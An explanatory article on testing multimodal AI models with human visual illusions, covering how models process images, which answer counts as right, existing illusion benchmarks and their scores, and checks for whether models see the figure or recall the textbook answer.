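# Testing multimodal AI models with human visual illusions and crowding

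## What visual illusions reveal, and how a multimodal model takes in an image

A visual illusion is an image whose appearance to people differs systematically from its measurable properties. The standard example is the Müller-Lyer figure, which the German sociologist Franz Carl Müller-Lyer described in 1889. It has two straight lines of equal length with short fins at their ends. The fins on one line fold back over the shaft, like arrowheads, while those on the other spread outwards. Most people see the line with the outward fins as clearly longer, and it looks just as much longer after they measure both lines with a ruler and find them equal.

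The two shafts are the targets, the parts the viewer judges. The fins are the inducers, the surrounding parts that distort the judgement. Without the fins the illusion disappears, and if the shafts swap fins, the other shaft looks longer.

In recent years researchers have begun to test multimodal models on such figures. These models, which many papers call vision-language models (VLMs), are AI systems such as Claude, GPT and Gemini that take images and text and answer in text. A test takes a minute to run, but interpreting the reply takes much longer, because a model can answer "the lower line looks longer" even if nothing happening inside it resembles what happens in a human viewer.

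### What the error gives away

A viewer who reports that a 12-centimetre line is longer than a 10-centimetre line tells a scientist almost nothing about vision, since nearly any method of comparing lengths gives that answer. The Müller-Lyer error is more informative because fewer methods would produce it. A visual system that measured each shaft on its own, for example, would not make the error. One explanation is that the visual system averages over the whole figure, including the fins. *Is visual perception WEIRD?* (Amir and Firestone, 2025) lists several others: the fins may shift the apparent position of the line's ends, the visual system may discard fine detail, or it may take the fins for the corners of a room and correct for distance. Other theories attribute the error to eye movements that overshoot the end of the line. Researchers have not settled on one explanation, and some now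 suspect that several mechanisms produce the effect together.

Ullman (2024), in *The Illusion-Illusion*, compares illusions to error messages, which can teach a programmer more than a passed check. Illusions also need not be defects. Carbon (2014), in *Understanding human perception by human-made illusions*, argues that perception strengthens sensory input so that people can act quickly, and that illusions show the constraints on this process.

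Pylyshyn (1999), in *Is vision continuous with cognition?*, calls a mental process cognitively penetrable if a change in what a person believes alters its output in a way that makes sense given the belief. Solving a crossword is penetrable because learning a fact can change the solver's answers. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, however, one line still looks longer even after a viewer has measured both with a ruler and knows they are equal. Pylyshyn concludes that an early part of vision is cognitively impenetrable, and that knowledge acts only before it, by directing attention, or after it, when the viewer identifies what is there. An error that persists when the viewer knows better therefore probably arises in perception and not in reasoning about the figure.

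The persistence of illusions has limits. Wincza, Hartley and colleagues (2025), in *Specific visual expertise reduces susceptibility to visual illusions*, compared 44 specialists in reading medical scans with 107 students. One task used the Ebbinghaus illusion, in which the apparent size of a circle depends on the circles around it. When the surrounding circles were misleading, the specialists picked the truly larger circle 49% of the time and the students 29%. So years of looking at scans may go with a weaker illusion, while being told the correct information has a much smaller effect. The specialists were still wrong about half the time, though, and they had no advantage on one of the four illusions in the study.

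### Families of illusions

Test sets usually sort illusions by the property that people misjudge. Watanabe (2026), in *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, drew 25 classical figures in six categories. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, sorted 27 into three broader groups: size and length, brightness and colour, and orientation. The families below cover most of the illusions a tester will meet.

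| Family | Example | What the image contains | What people report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length and size | Ebbinghaus circles | Two equal discs, one among large discs and one among small ones | The disc among small ones looks larger |
| Orientation | Café wall | Straight, parallel lines between rows of staggered dark and light tiles | The lines look tilted or bent |
| Lightness and colour | Checker shadow | Two squares of the same grey, one of them in the shadow of a cylinder | The square in the shadow looks lighter |
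| Illusory contours | Kanizsa triangle | Separate fragments with gaps between them | A complete triangle lies on top |
| Motion | Rotating snakes | Still rings whose segments repeat a fixed order of brightness | The rings turn |
| Depth | Shepard tables | Two identical parallelograms that form the tops of two tables | One tabletop looks longer |
| Ambiguous figures | Duck-rabbit | A single drawing of a head | A duck or a rabbit |

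The terms "target" and "inducer" fit some rows better than others. In the Kanizsa figure, the fragments induce a contour where the page is blank. There are no two targets to compare, so the question has to be whether a triangle is there. The duck-rabbit is an ambiguous figure, with nothing a viewer could measure and get wrong. Watanabe excluded ambiguous figures because they have no single correct answer.

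Rogers (2022), in *When is an illusion not an illusion?*, argues that "illusion" has no coherent definition, because many different things could count as the reality from which perception departs. A tester can manage this difficulty by naming the property in advance, such as length in pixels or the grey value of a square, and measuring it in the image file.

### From pixels to an answer

Unlike a person looking at the figure, a multimodal model receives a processed copy, and large images are shrunk before they reach it. In OpenAI's example, GPT-6 Astra receives a square image 2,048 pixels wide at 1,600 pixels when the detail setting is "high". At that scale, a four-pixel difference between two lines becomes a difference of about three. The "original" setting keeps this image at full size. According to Anthropic's *Vision* guide, older Claude models receive a 1,920 × 1,080 image at 1,456 ×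 819, while Claude 4.7 and later models receive it at full size. A careful tester resizes the image beforehand so that the model processes the same image the tester saved, and Anthropic publishes code that computes the exact size.

The model then divides the image into square patches, which measure 28 × 28 pixels for Claude and 32 × 32 for many of OpenAI's models. Anthropic calls each patch a visual token, by analogy with the tokens (words or pieces of words) into which a language model divides text. Watanabe's drawings measured 1,200 × 900 pixels, so each one takes up 43 columns and 33 rows of Claude's patches, or 1,419 visual tokens, and fits within Anthropic's limits without shrinking. A 600-pixel shaft in such a drawing crosses about 21 patches. The model isn't given the shaft's length, so it has to work it out from which patches contain the line and where the line stops inside the patches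 at each end.

What happens after that is easiest to describe for open models, whose parts researchers can inspect. Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models*, studied three of them and distinguish three components:

- The visual encoder, a neural network for images, turns the patches into lists of numbers and passes them through many layers, in which information from different patches mixes.
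- The adapter converts the encoder's output into a form that the language model can take in.
- The language model combines the converted image with the question and writes the answer one token at a time.

The last step, passing visual tokens to the language model, differs between designs. LLaVA-OneVision and InternVL3 insert the tokens into the prompt alongside the words, whereas LLaMA-3.2 gives the language model access to them at layers throughout the network. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) examines the common design, in which developers connect a language model already trained on text to an image encoder through a small translation network. They then train the combination, usually on questions about images.

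The encoder mixes information between patches, which is relevant to the study of illusions. Tartaglini and colleagues gave models pairs of simple scatter plots. For the patches that contained data points, they replaced the encoder's numbers for one plot with its numbers for the other. At the encoder's first layer, the swap always made the model give the answer for the other plot. In deeper layers the swap worked less well, because information about the points had spread to other patches. If the same happens with a Müller-Lyer figure, the numbers for a patch on the shaft will come to carry information about the fins. An inducer could distort a target through this mixing, though the scatter plots do not show that it does.

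### Where an odd answer can come from

If a model calls two equal lines unequal, the cause may be the image encoder, the link between the encoder and the language model, or what the language model learned in training.

An encoder can produce an illusion with no language involved. *MindSet* (2024), a toolbox for running psychological experiments on neural networks, cites two studies that found a Müller-Lyer effect in VGG-19, a network that only classifies images. One of them also found it in ResNet-101, a similar network. The toolbox also describes a way to test other networks. The experimenter trains a small read-out program to predict line length from the network's internal activity, using images in which the fins lie scattered away from the line. The program then predicts the line lengths in the intact figure. If it overestimates the shaft with spreading fins and underestimates the other,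 the distortion is already present in the network's representation of the image. Amir and Firestone point out that the statistics of natural scenes are enough to produce the illusion, so a network that learns from photographs could plausibly acquire it. However, a wrong answer about two nearly equal lines may only reflect an encoder that is too coarse, since OpenAI warns that its models struggle with tasks that need precise spatial localisation.

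The link can fail even when the encoder has captured the relevant information. In the scatter-plot study, some models often reported the wrong coordinates for a data point, yet a linear probe (a simple classifier that reads a network's internal numbers) could recover the right ones from the encoder. Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, found a similar pattern in six open models by blurring the part of an image that a question was about. On 83 image-question pairs, probes distinguished the blurred image from the clean one 72–79% of the time (chance is 50%), but the models' answers changed on only 2–11% of the pairs. Zhang chose these pairs because the output of one of the six models, Qwen3-VL, had hardly changed on them, so that model's low rate of change follows from the selection. The selection does not explain the low rates for the other five models, which are evidence that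 visual information goes unused. However, as Tartaglini and colleagues caution about their own probes, a probe can read features that the model has no way of using.

Other work finds that information is lost at different points along the same route. *Lost in Embeddings* (2025) found that the adapter changed 40–60% of the rankings of which images most resemble one another. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) found that, on tasks that require separating objects from their background, visual information built up over the first two-thirds of the language model and then dropped steeply.

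Unlike the other influences on a model's answers, prior knowledge has no counterpart in the classic account of human illusions. Sun and colleagues asked GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model of 2025, pairs of opposite questions ("same?" and "different?") about famous figures. It answered both correctly for 91.7% of the original illusions, but for only 4.5% of altered images that looked like the famous figure but had targets that truly differed. When the inducers, the parts of the figure that cause the illusion, were removed from the altered images, the rate was 52.2%. GPT-5 therefore missed many differences even without the inducers, but with them it missed nearly all. Most likely, the model recognised the figure and recalled the answer that usually goes with it.

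Wang and Wang (2026), in *Seeing the Evidence, Missing the Answer*, observed the same thing even when the evidence was plainly visible. They gave models from Google's Gemini Flash family tools for drawing on an image. In the Hering illusion, straight lines look bowed, but some of the test images contained lines that really were bowed. The model drew a straight reference line in the right place, and the target visibly curved away from it, yet the model often reported that the target was straight. Wang and Wang suspect that training data contain almost only genuine illusions with captions explaining them, and so rarely include a Hering figure with curved lines. They did not test this explanation directly.

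No single cause explains every model's answers. In the comparison by Sun and colleagues, the smallest Qwen2.5-VL model answered correctly on only 10.7% of the altered images without inducers. A model that fails on these images has a problem with basic vision or with the questions, so we can learn little about illusions or memory from its answers on the full illusion.

### What people and models do not share

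Human vision is sharp only in the fovea, a small region at the centre of the retina, so people move their eyes to see different parts of a scene clearly. Some illusions depend on this, such as the Hermann grid, in which grey blobs appear at the crossings of white bars except where the viewer is looking directly. A model that cuts an image into equal patches has no centre of gaze, so the instruction "look straight at the crossing" has no obvious meaning for it. This difference also complicates tests of crowding, which is the loss of the ability to identify a visible object because other objects are near it. Experimenters control where human subjects look during these tests, but such a model has no gaze to control.

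Experimenters also control viewing time, often showing an image for a fraction of a second. A model has no viewing time in this sense, because the whole image stays available while it writes its answer. Wang and Wang's system had tools to crop and enlarge parts of an image over as many as ten rounds, which is a rough substitute for shifting one's gaze. In Scientific American's *What Does an AI Do When It Sees an Optical Illusion?*, the neuroscientist Joel Zylberberg describes feedback loops that help brains fill in gaps. In the usual transformer model, by contrast, information runs one way, from input to output.

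Models have learnt from a great deal of text, and nearly every famous illusion appears online with its name, an explanation and a description of how it looks to people. This undermines the test that works so well for humans. When Watanabe told two Claude models that the targets were equal and then asked how they looked, 71–89% of the answers still followed the illusion, depending on the model and its settings, much as a person's would. But people have often written that these figures look unequal even though they are equal, and a model that had learnt to repeat this would give the same answers with no distortion in its vision. Watanabe concludes that the data cannot be used to distinguish between these two explanations.

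Even with an unpublished image, it can be unclear why a model answers as people do. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a computer engineer at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, showed GPT-4V, an earlier OpenAI model, his own blue-filtered photograph of sashimi, which he had never posted online. The model described the sashimi as pink, the colour people see, rather than the colour of the pixels. It may have used context to work out the colour, as people do, or it may have answered pink because sashimi usually is.

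To learn about perception from the reply "the lower line looks longer", a tester has to rule out these other ways of producing it. Drawing a new figure reduces the risk of contamination, in which the training data include the test images, close variants of them or their explanations. Removing the fins and making one shaft longer shows whether the model can detect a difference in length at all; Watanabe's models did so in 77–100% of calls when the difference was 10%. The tester then has to swap the fins and check that the answer changes with them. To compare the strength of the effect with that in people, the tester must also vary the shaft lengths step by step and estimate the point of subjective equality, at which the model chooses each line equally often, and the just noticeable difference, the smallest difference it detects at a set rate. Before scoring the answers, the tester has to decide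 whether the right one is "the same", which matches the measured lengths, or "the lower one", which nearly every human viewer would say.

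## Deciding which answer counts as right, and what existing benchmarks score

A model shown an Ebbinghaus figure with two equal red circles might be asked, "Which circle is bigger?" The reply "they are the same size" matches the circles' sizes in pixels, while "the left one" matches what most people see. In *Do Large Vision-Language Models Distinguish between the Actual and Apparent Features*, Shinozaki, Doi and colleagues (2025) call these the actual and apparent features of the image. The two coincide in most pictures but differ by definition in an illusion. An accuracy of 80% on a set of illusions could therefore mean that a model usually judges the actual features correctly or that it usually makes the same errors as people, depending on which answer the tester counts as right.

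Wording removes part of the ambiguity. "Which circle is bigger?" is a physical question, about the circles' actual sizes, and "which circle appears bigger?" is an appearance question, about how they look. Shinozaki and colleagues criticize three earlier benchmarks for never telling the model which kind of question to answer.

A question about a photograph can also refer to the scene it shows. One earlier benchmark includes a picture of several cars that each cover the same area of the image, though the furthest looks the largest. Its makers scored "all the cars are the same size" as the right answer to "which car is the largest?" Shinozaki and colleagues point out that this is true only of the image, since a distant car that covers as much of it as a near one must be bigger. For this reason, they used only flat, abstract figures. A tester who uses photographs has to say whether the question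 is about the image or the scene.

### What each standard is for

A model that reads a gauge, compares two bars in a chart or checks a part against a drawing should give the physical answer, and its makers will count any human-like error as a fault. In *IllusionVQA*, Shahgir, Sayeed and colleagues (2024) were thinking of robots that have to cope with deceptive designs and partly hidden objects as they move around.

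Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Visual Illusions in Language*, focused instead on conversation. Two people looking at the checker-shadow figure will both take "the darker square" to mean the square outside the shadow. A machine that compares only grey values can't identify that square, because the two values are equal. To interpret the phrase, it has to account for how the figure looks to the speaker. It also has to account for how things look to people when a designer asks whether two buttons will look the same size on a page.

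A model used for conversation doesn't need to be susceptible to the illusion. Shinozaki and colleagues note that a model could be immune to it and still describe how such figures look to people. Such a model could answer both questions correctly. Researchers who want a model to stand in for human vision need its error to come from the image, not from text about the illusion, and to match the human error in direction and roughly in strength.

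### Human-like answers and measured facts

GVIL (2023), the earliest of the main benchmarks, counts the human answer as right. Zhang and colleagues edited 16 source images into 100 and wrote 1,600 test items on them, covering three kinds of colour illusion and two kinds of size illusion. In the main task, the model is shown two versions of a display, one with inducers and one without, and is asked whether two objects are the same in each. Answering "same" without the inducers and "different" with them counts as human-like, while answering "same" both times counts as "no illusion". If the model answers "different" without the inducers, it has failed the control and the item is excluded.

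Across 12 models from four families, 15.6% of answers were human-like and 35.4% showed no illusion. In the other 49%, the model failed the control or gave no usable answer. The other tasks asked models to pick the object a phrase refers to, describe an object, or draw a box around a named object, such as "the smaller orange ball". The highest human-like rates on these tasks were 14.0%, 11.2% and 44.5%, respectively. The research team supplied the human answers, and no outside participants confirmed them.

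Which model looks best depends on the standard. In the Unified-IO family, the smallest model gave 33 human-like answers and 221 "no illusion" answers in the main task, while the largest gave 142 human-like answers and 34 "no illusion" answers. The largest model ranks first of the twelve by the human standard and last by the physical standard. Zhang and colleagues describe the trend with size as closer alignment with people, but an engineer who wanted measurements would call it a decline. The trend is tentative because each family tested for it had only four sizes, and three of the eight correlations were significant at the usual 5% level.

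There is also some evidence that the inducers were responsible. In another model family, OFA, larger models gave more internal weight to the ball that people would call smaller. Without the inducers, they split the weight almost evenly between the two balls.

*HallusionBench* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) counts the physically true answer as correct. It has 346 images, 181 of them edited by hand, and 1,129 yes/no questions about charts, maps, video frames and other images. Only 144 of the questions concern famous illusions, half of them on original figures and half on edited ones. The questions form 455 groups, and within a group the same question applies to every version of an image. GPT-4V, OpenAI's leading model at the time, answered 67.58% of single questions correctly, but got every version right in only 31.42% of the groups, compared with 15.60% for random answers. The label "Human"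 on two rows of the results refers to people who graded the models' replies. The benchmark has no human baseline (a score for people on the same questions).

### Hidden pictures and trick photographs

Later benchmarks are larger, but much of what they call illusion is some other kind of visual trick. Shahgir and colleagues gathered more than 3,500 images from optical-illusion websites and kept 374. Their main test has 435 multiple-choice questions in 12 categories. Only 101 of these test distortions of size, angle or colour, or circles that look like a spiral. The rest involve impossible objects, confusing photographs, hidden figures, surfaces painted to look like something else, and similar tricks.

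To find a face hidden among trees, a viewer has to recognise a shape. The picture has no equal targets to compare and no inducer that biases the judgement one way. Once the viewer has found the face, appearance and fact agree, so only one answer is right. A photograph with a misleading viewpoint is similar, since most viewers can work out what it shows after a second look. But in the Müller-Lyer illusion, the lines still look unequal to viewers who know they are equal.

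The IllusionVQA results show what happens when both kinds of item go into one score. Three students took the test under instructions to choose how things truly are, with permission to zoom in. Their majority answer was right 91.03% of the time. In an update from July 2024, GPT-4o reached 67.12% with four solved examples in its prompt. Regrouping the category scores gives a different picture:

| Items in IllusionVQA | People | GPT-4o |
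|---|---|---|
| Size, angle, colour and spiral distortions (101) | 68% | 84% |
| Everything else (334) | 98% | 62% |

People lost marks mainly on the classic distortions, where they reported what they saw even though the instructions told them not to. GPT-4o scored higher there, but its answers may reflect a memorized pattern that the targets in such figures are usually equal. Its results also call for caution because its score on the size items rose from 45.65% without solved examples to 93.47% with them. One of the four examples was a size illusion, which may only have indicated the kind of answer the testers wanted.

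The low score on the other items also needs a correction. To exclude illusions that models had already learned, Shahgir and colleagues discarded any image that GPT-4V could detect as an illusion and describe accurately. The remaining set is therefore harder for GPT-4V, and probably for closely related models, than an ordinary collection.

Two other benchmarks from 2024 consist entirely of hidden pictures. For IllusionBench, described in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Hemmat, Davies and colleagues used an image generator to arrange the parts of a scene, such as the houses of a medieval village, into the outline of an animal, a logo or some other shape. The benchmark has 32,505 images in three subsets, and the model has to name the shape from a list. Most models scored 10–30%, and they named the scene more readily than the shape. The researchers used only outlines that a model could recognise on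 a plain background, so unfamiliar shapes do not explain the failures. Human annotators scored 95.6–97.2%, but they had seen instructions and solved examples, and Hemmat and colleagues warn against comparing human and model scores directly.

*Illusory VQA* (Rostamkhani, Ansari and colleagues, 2024) tests models on digits, clothes, animals and strings of characters hidden in generated scenes by a similar method. Naming the hidden item counts as right, and naming the visible scene counts as wrong. If an image contains nothing hidden, the right answer is "no illusion". GPT-4o found 37.47% of the digits, 16.67% of the clothes and 34.89% of the animals. People, who judged a tenth of each set, scored 96.69%, 74.6% and 93.03%. When the animals appeared in ordinary pictures, GPT-4o correctly named every one it gave an answer for, so the difficulty came from hiding them. Blurring the images beforehand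 removed much of the difficulty.

These tests are useful for checking whether a model can take in the overall shape of an image, but they don't measure how accurately it judges line lengths or whether Müller-Lyer figures fool it.

*IllusionBench+* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which is unrelated to IllusionBench, also mixes the two kinds. It has 1,051 images and 5,548 questions about them. More than half the images (597) are photographs of real scenes. In one, a man with his mouth open stands behind a can that someone is holding close to the camera, and the statement "the man is drinking from the can" is false. Another 245 images contain no illusion, 26 are colour-blindness plates with hidden patterns, and only 164 are classic illusions. The last 19 are "trap" images, which look like classic figures but have different physical properties.

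GPT-4o scored 80.59% on the true-or-false statements and 76.75% on the multiple-choice questions. Two people who worked through a sample of 200 images averaged 92.34% and 89.75%. Since fewer than one image in six is a classic illusion, the 80.59% mainly reflects performance on photographs and ordinary pictures. On the true-or-false statements, GPT-4o scored 76.53% for the classic illusions alone and 50% for the traps.

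### Asking for both answers

The set that Shinozaki and colleagues presented at the CogSci conference in 2025 is much smaller, but it separates the two standards by asking the model both a physical question and an appearance question about every image, each with three options. The set has 28 illusions of 14 types and 28 real-difference images, which resemble the illusions but have targets that really differ. In the real-difference version of the Ebbinghaus figure, for example, the circle that looks bigger is bigger. Each of these 56 images has a control image, which is the same display without the inducers.

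The researchers checked a sample of the images with 52 people before testing any model. They dropped their version of the Ponzo illusion, in which two equal lines should look unequal, because only 28.9% of participants saw a difference. This check is sensible for anyone who draws new figures, because "the left one looks longer" is the right answer to the appearance question only if the figure fools people.

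GPT-4o answered both questions correctly for 75.0% of the genuine illusions. A majority of participants did so for 62.5%, and all their errors were on the physical question. GPT-4o's higher score is weak evidence that it understands illusions better than people do, because it did much worse on real-difference versions of the figures it had got right. It answered both questions correctly for 14.3% of these, and people did so for 100%. In 81.0% of cases, GPT-4o correctly said that one target looked bigger but wrongly said that the two were the same size. Claude 3.5 scored 60.7% on the genuine figures and 0% on the matching real-difference images.

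But Claude 3.5 also made the same mistake on 88.2% of the matching control images, which had a real difference and no inducers, so the inducers cannot have caused those errors. The prompts may have contributed, because they told the model to ignore either how the figure appears or what it really contains, and a model could take this as a hint that the two must differ. Shinozaki and colleagues acknowledge that they have no independent evidence that models master the difference between "is" and "appears".

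### Newer models and the comparison table

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 date from 2024, so their scores are out of date. More recent results come from newer test sets, so they don't show how far models have improved on the old ones. *Seeing Is Believing?* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,004 multiple-choice questions about illusions and about anomalies such as a hand with six fingers, and the correct answer is the one that matches the physical content of the image. Google's Gemini-3-pro scored highest of the models, with 69.23%, compared with 93.30% for people. It scored lowest on anomalies, at about 44%. On geometric and spatial illusions it scored 81–90%, depending on how the researchers graded the replies.

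The grading method can greatly change a model's score. On motion illusions, Gemini-3-pro scored 69.87% when a program searched its replies for the chosen letter and 99.36% when another language model judged them. A tester who sees a low score should read some of the replies before drawing conclusions about the model's vision.

*Can LVLMs Uncover the Truth Behind Visual Illusions?* (Zhao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 650 photographs with more than 3,000 questions. Gemini-3.1-Pro scored 61.39% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 59.22%. The researchers kept a photograph only if three annotators' first impressions of it matched the mistake described by the person who uploaded it. The set therefore records both what people see in each photograph and what is actually there, which most earlier sets do not. The researchers chose photographs because models are likely to have memorised the classic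 figures. However, they found the photographs by searching online for "optical illusions in the real world", so training data could contain many of these too.

| Benchmark | Images and questions | Answer that earns the mark | People | Main model result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GVIL (2023), Zhang and colleagues | 100 images, 1,600 items: same or different, choose, describe, locate | What people see | Research team's own answers | 15.6% human-like in the main task, mean of 12 models |
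| HallusionBench (2023), Guan and colleagues | 346 images, 1,129 yes/no questions, 144 on illusions | Physical fact | None | GPT-4V: 31.42% of question groups |
| IllusionVQA (2024), Shahgir and colleagues | 435 multiple-choice questions in the main test | Physical fact | 91.03% | GPT-4o: 67.12% |
| IllusionBench (2024), Hemmat and colleagues | 32,505 generated scenes, name the shape | Hidden shape | 95.6–97.2%, not directly comparable | Most models: 10–30% |
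| Illusory VQA (2024), Rostamkhani and colleagues | 6,886 test images, name the hidden item | Hidden item, or "no illusion" | 96.69% on digits | GPT-4o: 37.47% on digits |
| IllusionBench+ (2025), Zhang and colleagues | 1,051 images, 5,548 true-or-false and multiple-choice questions | Physical fact, and whether an illusion is present | 92.34% on true-or-false | GPT-4o: 80.59% on true-or-false |
| CogSci set (2025), Shinozaki and colleagues | 112 images, a physical and an appearance question on each | Both | Genuine 62.5%, real-difference 100% | GPT-4o: genuine 75.0%, real-difference 14.3% |
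| VIA-Bench (2026), Hou and colleagues | 1,004 multiple-choice questions | Physical fact | 93.30% | Gemini-3-pro: 69.23% |

Human scores vary as much as model scores. People got 63.04% of the size items right in IllusionVQA and 98.75% of the geometric and spatial items in VIA-Bench, although both benchmarks count the physically correct answer as right. Differences in images, answer options and instructions could all contribute. So could familiarity, because a person who knows the Ebbinghaus figure can also answer "the same" from memory. Shinozaki and colleagues did not ask their participants which illusions they already knew. The gap between a model and human level on one benchmark therefore can't be assumed to hold on another.

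### What a fixed answer can score

Suppose a model ignores the image and always answers "the same". A tester asks whether the targets are physically equal in 100 figures, 50 with equal targets and 50 with different ones, and the model scores 50%. If the tester uses only the classic figures, where the targets are always equal, the model scores 100%. If the tester keeps the classic figures but asks whether the targets look equal, the same answers score 0%.

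A model trained on text about illusions can score higher still by answering "they are equal" to the physical question and "the left one" to the appearance question, whatever the image contains. On classic figures that favour the left target, it answers both correctly. On images where the targets really differ, it still answers the appearance question correctly but gets the physical question wrong, as GPT-4o did in 81.0% of the cases in the CogSci study.

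Some models score about what they would if they always gave the same answer. In IllusionBench+, 57% of the true-or-false statements are false, so always answering "true" would score 43%. CogVLM (43.08%), the smaller LLaVA-1.5 (43.33%) and Qwen-VL-Chat (43.91%), three open models with a strong tendency to answer "true", all scored close to that. On the trap images, all three scored 52.63%, slightly above GPT-4o, presumably because just over half of the statements about those images are true.

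GPT-4o's 50% on the traps is hard to interpret, because a model could score about 50% either by mistaking the traps for the original figures or by guessing. Zhang and colleagues label the trap images as containing an illusion, even though their physical properties differ from those of the originals. A model that mistakes a trap for the original therefore gets a mark for saying there is an illusion and loses one for describing the figure wrongly.

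Hou and colleagues ran a more direct check by giving their questions to GPT-4-Turbo without any images. It scored 87.95% on motion illusions, where chance is 32.69%. Gemini-2.5-pro, which did receive the images, scored 46.54%. GPT-4-Turbo probably scored so high because a still picture cannot move, so a model can often pick the right option from the question alone. It also scored 61.11% on geometric and spatial illusions, about twice the chance rate. The researchers had tried to write questions whose wording gave nothing away, and had shuffled the options and reversed some of the questions, but this was not enough in at least two of the six categories.

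Any new test should include a blind run, which takes little effort. It also helps to score in pairs, matching each classic figure with a real-difference image and giving a mark only when the model gets the physical question right on both. A model that always answers "the same" then scores 0%, as does one that repeats the textbook answer, while one that guesses between two options scores 25%. The tester should also report results for equal and unequal images separately, since a model can score 50% overall by always answering "the same", always answering "different", or guessing.

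## Checking whether a model sees the image or remembers the figure

Pairing each classic figure with an image that contains a real difference detects a model that gives the same answer to everything, but it doesn't show how a model reached its answer. A model that calls the two Ebbinghaus circles equal may have compared them or recalled the textbook answer. It can recall that answer only if its training data contained the figure or something closely tied to it.

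### Three kinds of contamination

Suppose a tester downloads an Ebbinghaus figure from an encyclopedia and asks a model whether the two orange circles are the same size. The model's training data may have included that file. Even if not, it very probably included other Ebbinghaus figures in different colours and sizes, most of them with equal circles. It will also have included text explaining that the circles look unequal but are the same size. A model that can name the figure can take the answer from this text.

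A developer can delete training files that match the test files, or a tester can draw a new image that has no match. Both methods deal only with copies of the test image. A new Ebbinghaus figure with green circles still looks like many older ones, and comparing images does not find textbook passages that explain the illusion. Removing those explanations too would mean deleting much of the literature on perception from the training data.

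Leading models know the famous illusions. In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) showed five of these models six famous illusions and asked them to name each one, state the question people usually ask about it and give the correct answer. All five models got everything right. Zhang and colleagues (2025) likewise argue that the best models have already learned the classic figures used in other benchmarks. They built their own benchmark mainly from photographs of real scenes.

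Outsiders can't search the training data of closed models, so they have to infer contamination from the models' answers. They can rarely tell from these whether a model learned from a copy of the figure, an explanation of it or a similar figure. This matters little for most tests, because all three push the model towards the same textbook answer. An image for which that answer is false can reveal contamination from any of the three.

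### Look-alikes without the illusion

Ullman made such images for ten illusions in 2024. In these versions, the Müller-Lyer arrows had shafts of plainly different lengths, the Hermann grid had real grey squares at its crossings, and the duck-rabbit was an ordinary duck. The other seven figures were the Ebbinghaus circles, the checker shadow, the Kanizsa triangle, the café wall, two more illusions of brightness and colour, and a drawing of an elephant with an unclear number of legs. For every figure except the elephant, Ullman also drew a simple control that tested the same ability, such as counting the triangles in a picture of one triangle.

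Three leading models (GPT-4o, Claude 3 and a Gemini Pro model) and five smaller ones answered a short question about each image. Ullman scored each reply 1 if it was human-like and 0 if not. On the original illusions, both "the red circle is bigger" and "the red circle seems bigger, but they are the same" scored 1. On the look-alikes and controls, only the true answer did. An ordinary human viewer should therefore score close to 1 on all three kinds of image, though Ullman assumed this without testing people. A model that relies on recall should do well on the illusions and controls but fail on the look-alikes.

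The three leading models came close to the recall pattern. They recognised the illusions, but they also described most of the look-alikes as illusions. The five smaller models gave mixed answers and did poorly throughout, as would a model that gave much the same reply to every image.

The leading models departed from the recall pattern by also describing some of the plain controls as illusions, which surprised Ullman. The wording of the questions may have contributed. "Which is brighter, the square marked A or the square marked B?" is closely associated with the checker-shadow figure, so the question alone could prompt the textbook reply.

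In a second run, Ullman began each question with "In the following visual illusion". The three leading models then called all or nearly all of the look-alikes illusions and did much worse on the controls. This shows how easily a prompt can trigger the textbook answer, but it is weaker evidence about vision because the prompt wrongly called the look-alikes illusions, and a model might have relied on that wording. The study is small, with one look-alike per illusion, and Ullman presents it as showing that the failure exists, without measuring how common it is.

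Vo and colleagues used more images. In their benchmark, VLMBias, models mostly count things in altered pictures of familiar subjects, such as a dog with five legs or an Adidas logo with four stripes, but one of the seven tasks uses illusions. For that task, the researchers drew 132 images of the Müller-Lyer, Zöllner, Ebbinghaus, vertical-horizontal, Poggendorff and Ponzo figures. Half were originals and half were modified so that the correct answer reversed. Each image came in three sizes, for 396 in all, and the models answered yes-or-no questions such as "Are the two red circles equal in size?"

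The five models averaged 50.87%, which Vo and colleagues describe as close to random chance. The average is misleading, because most of the models were not guessing:

| Model | Originals correct | Modified images correct | Textbook answer on originals | Textbook answer on modified images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 92.17% | 5.05% | 92% | 95% |
| o3 | 91.67% | 9.09% | 92% | 91% |
| o4-mini | 90.40% | 12.12% | 90% | 88% |
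| Gemini-2.5 Pro | 73.16% | 26.52% | 73% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 42.68% | 65.91% | 43% | 34% |

The last two columns follow from the first two because each question has only two possible answers, so a wrong answer on a modified image must be the textbook answer. For the first four models, changing the targets hardly changed how often they gave the textbook answer. Gemini-2.5 Pro gave it for 73% of the images whether it was true or false. Sonnet 3.7 instead usually denied that the targets were equal. Its answers depended slightly more on the image, but the difference was only about nine points. GPT-5 and xAI's Grok-4, which Vo and colleagues tested later, also averaged close to 50%.

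These results show that the answers barely depended on the targets, but not why. Vo and colleagues did not report separately whether the models could see the same differences in length or size without the inducers, so some modifications may have been too subtle for the models to see. Image size was probably not the main problem, because tripling it raised accuracy across the seven tasks by less than three points.

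Evidence from the other tasks does point to recall. A linear probe trained on the visual encoder of a small open model distinguished four-legged from five-legged mammals with 95.26% accuracy. The full model scored 49.71% and answered "four" for 99.43% of the five-legged animals. The same model scored 65.52% at telling four plain rectangles from five, which is still poor but suggests that some of its errors on the animals came from prior knowledge of how many legs animals have. Printing the subject's name above the picture, for example "Ebbinghaus illusion", lowered the five leading models' average score over all seven tasks from 17.05% to 12.56%.

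People also fall back on what they know when they have too little time to look. In a study of 78 participants, those who saw an animal for 0.2 seconds counted its legs correctly in 50% of the altered pictures, while those who had two seconds did so in 93.75%. The five models, which had no such time limit, averaged 2.12%.

### Adding controls and opposite questions

Sun and colleagues filled the gap in the VLMBias illusion task with a larger set called VI-Probe, presented at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2026. It covers 27 illusions: eleven of size and length, seven of brightness and colour, and nine of orientation. A program draws each original illusion and ten versions with a real difference, then redraws them all without the inducers.

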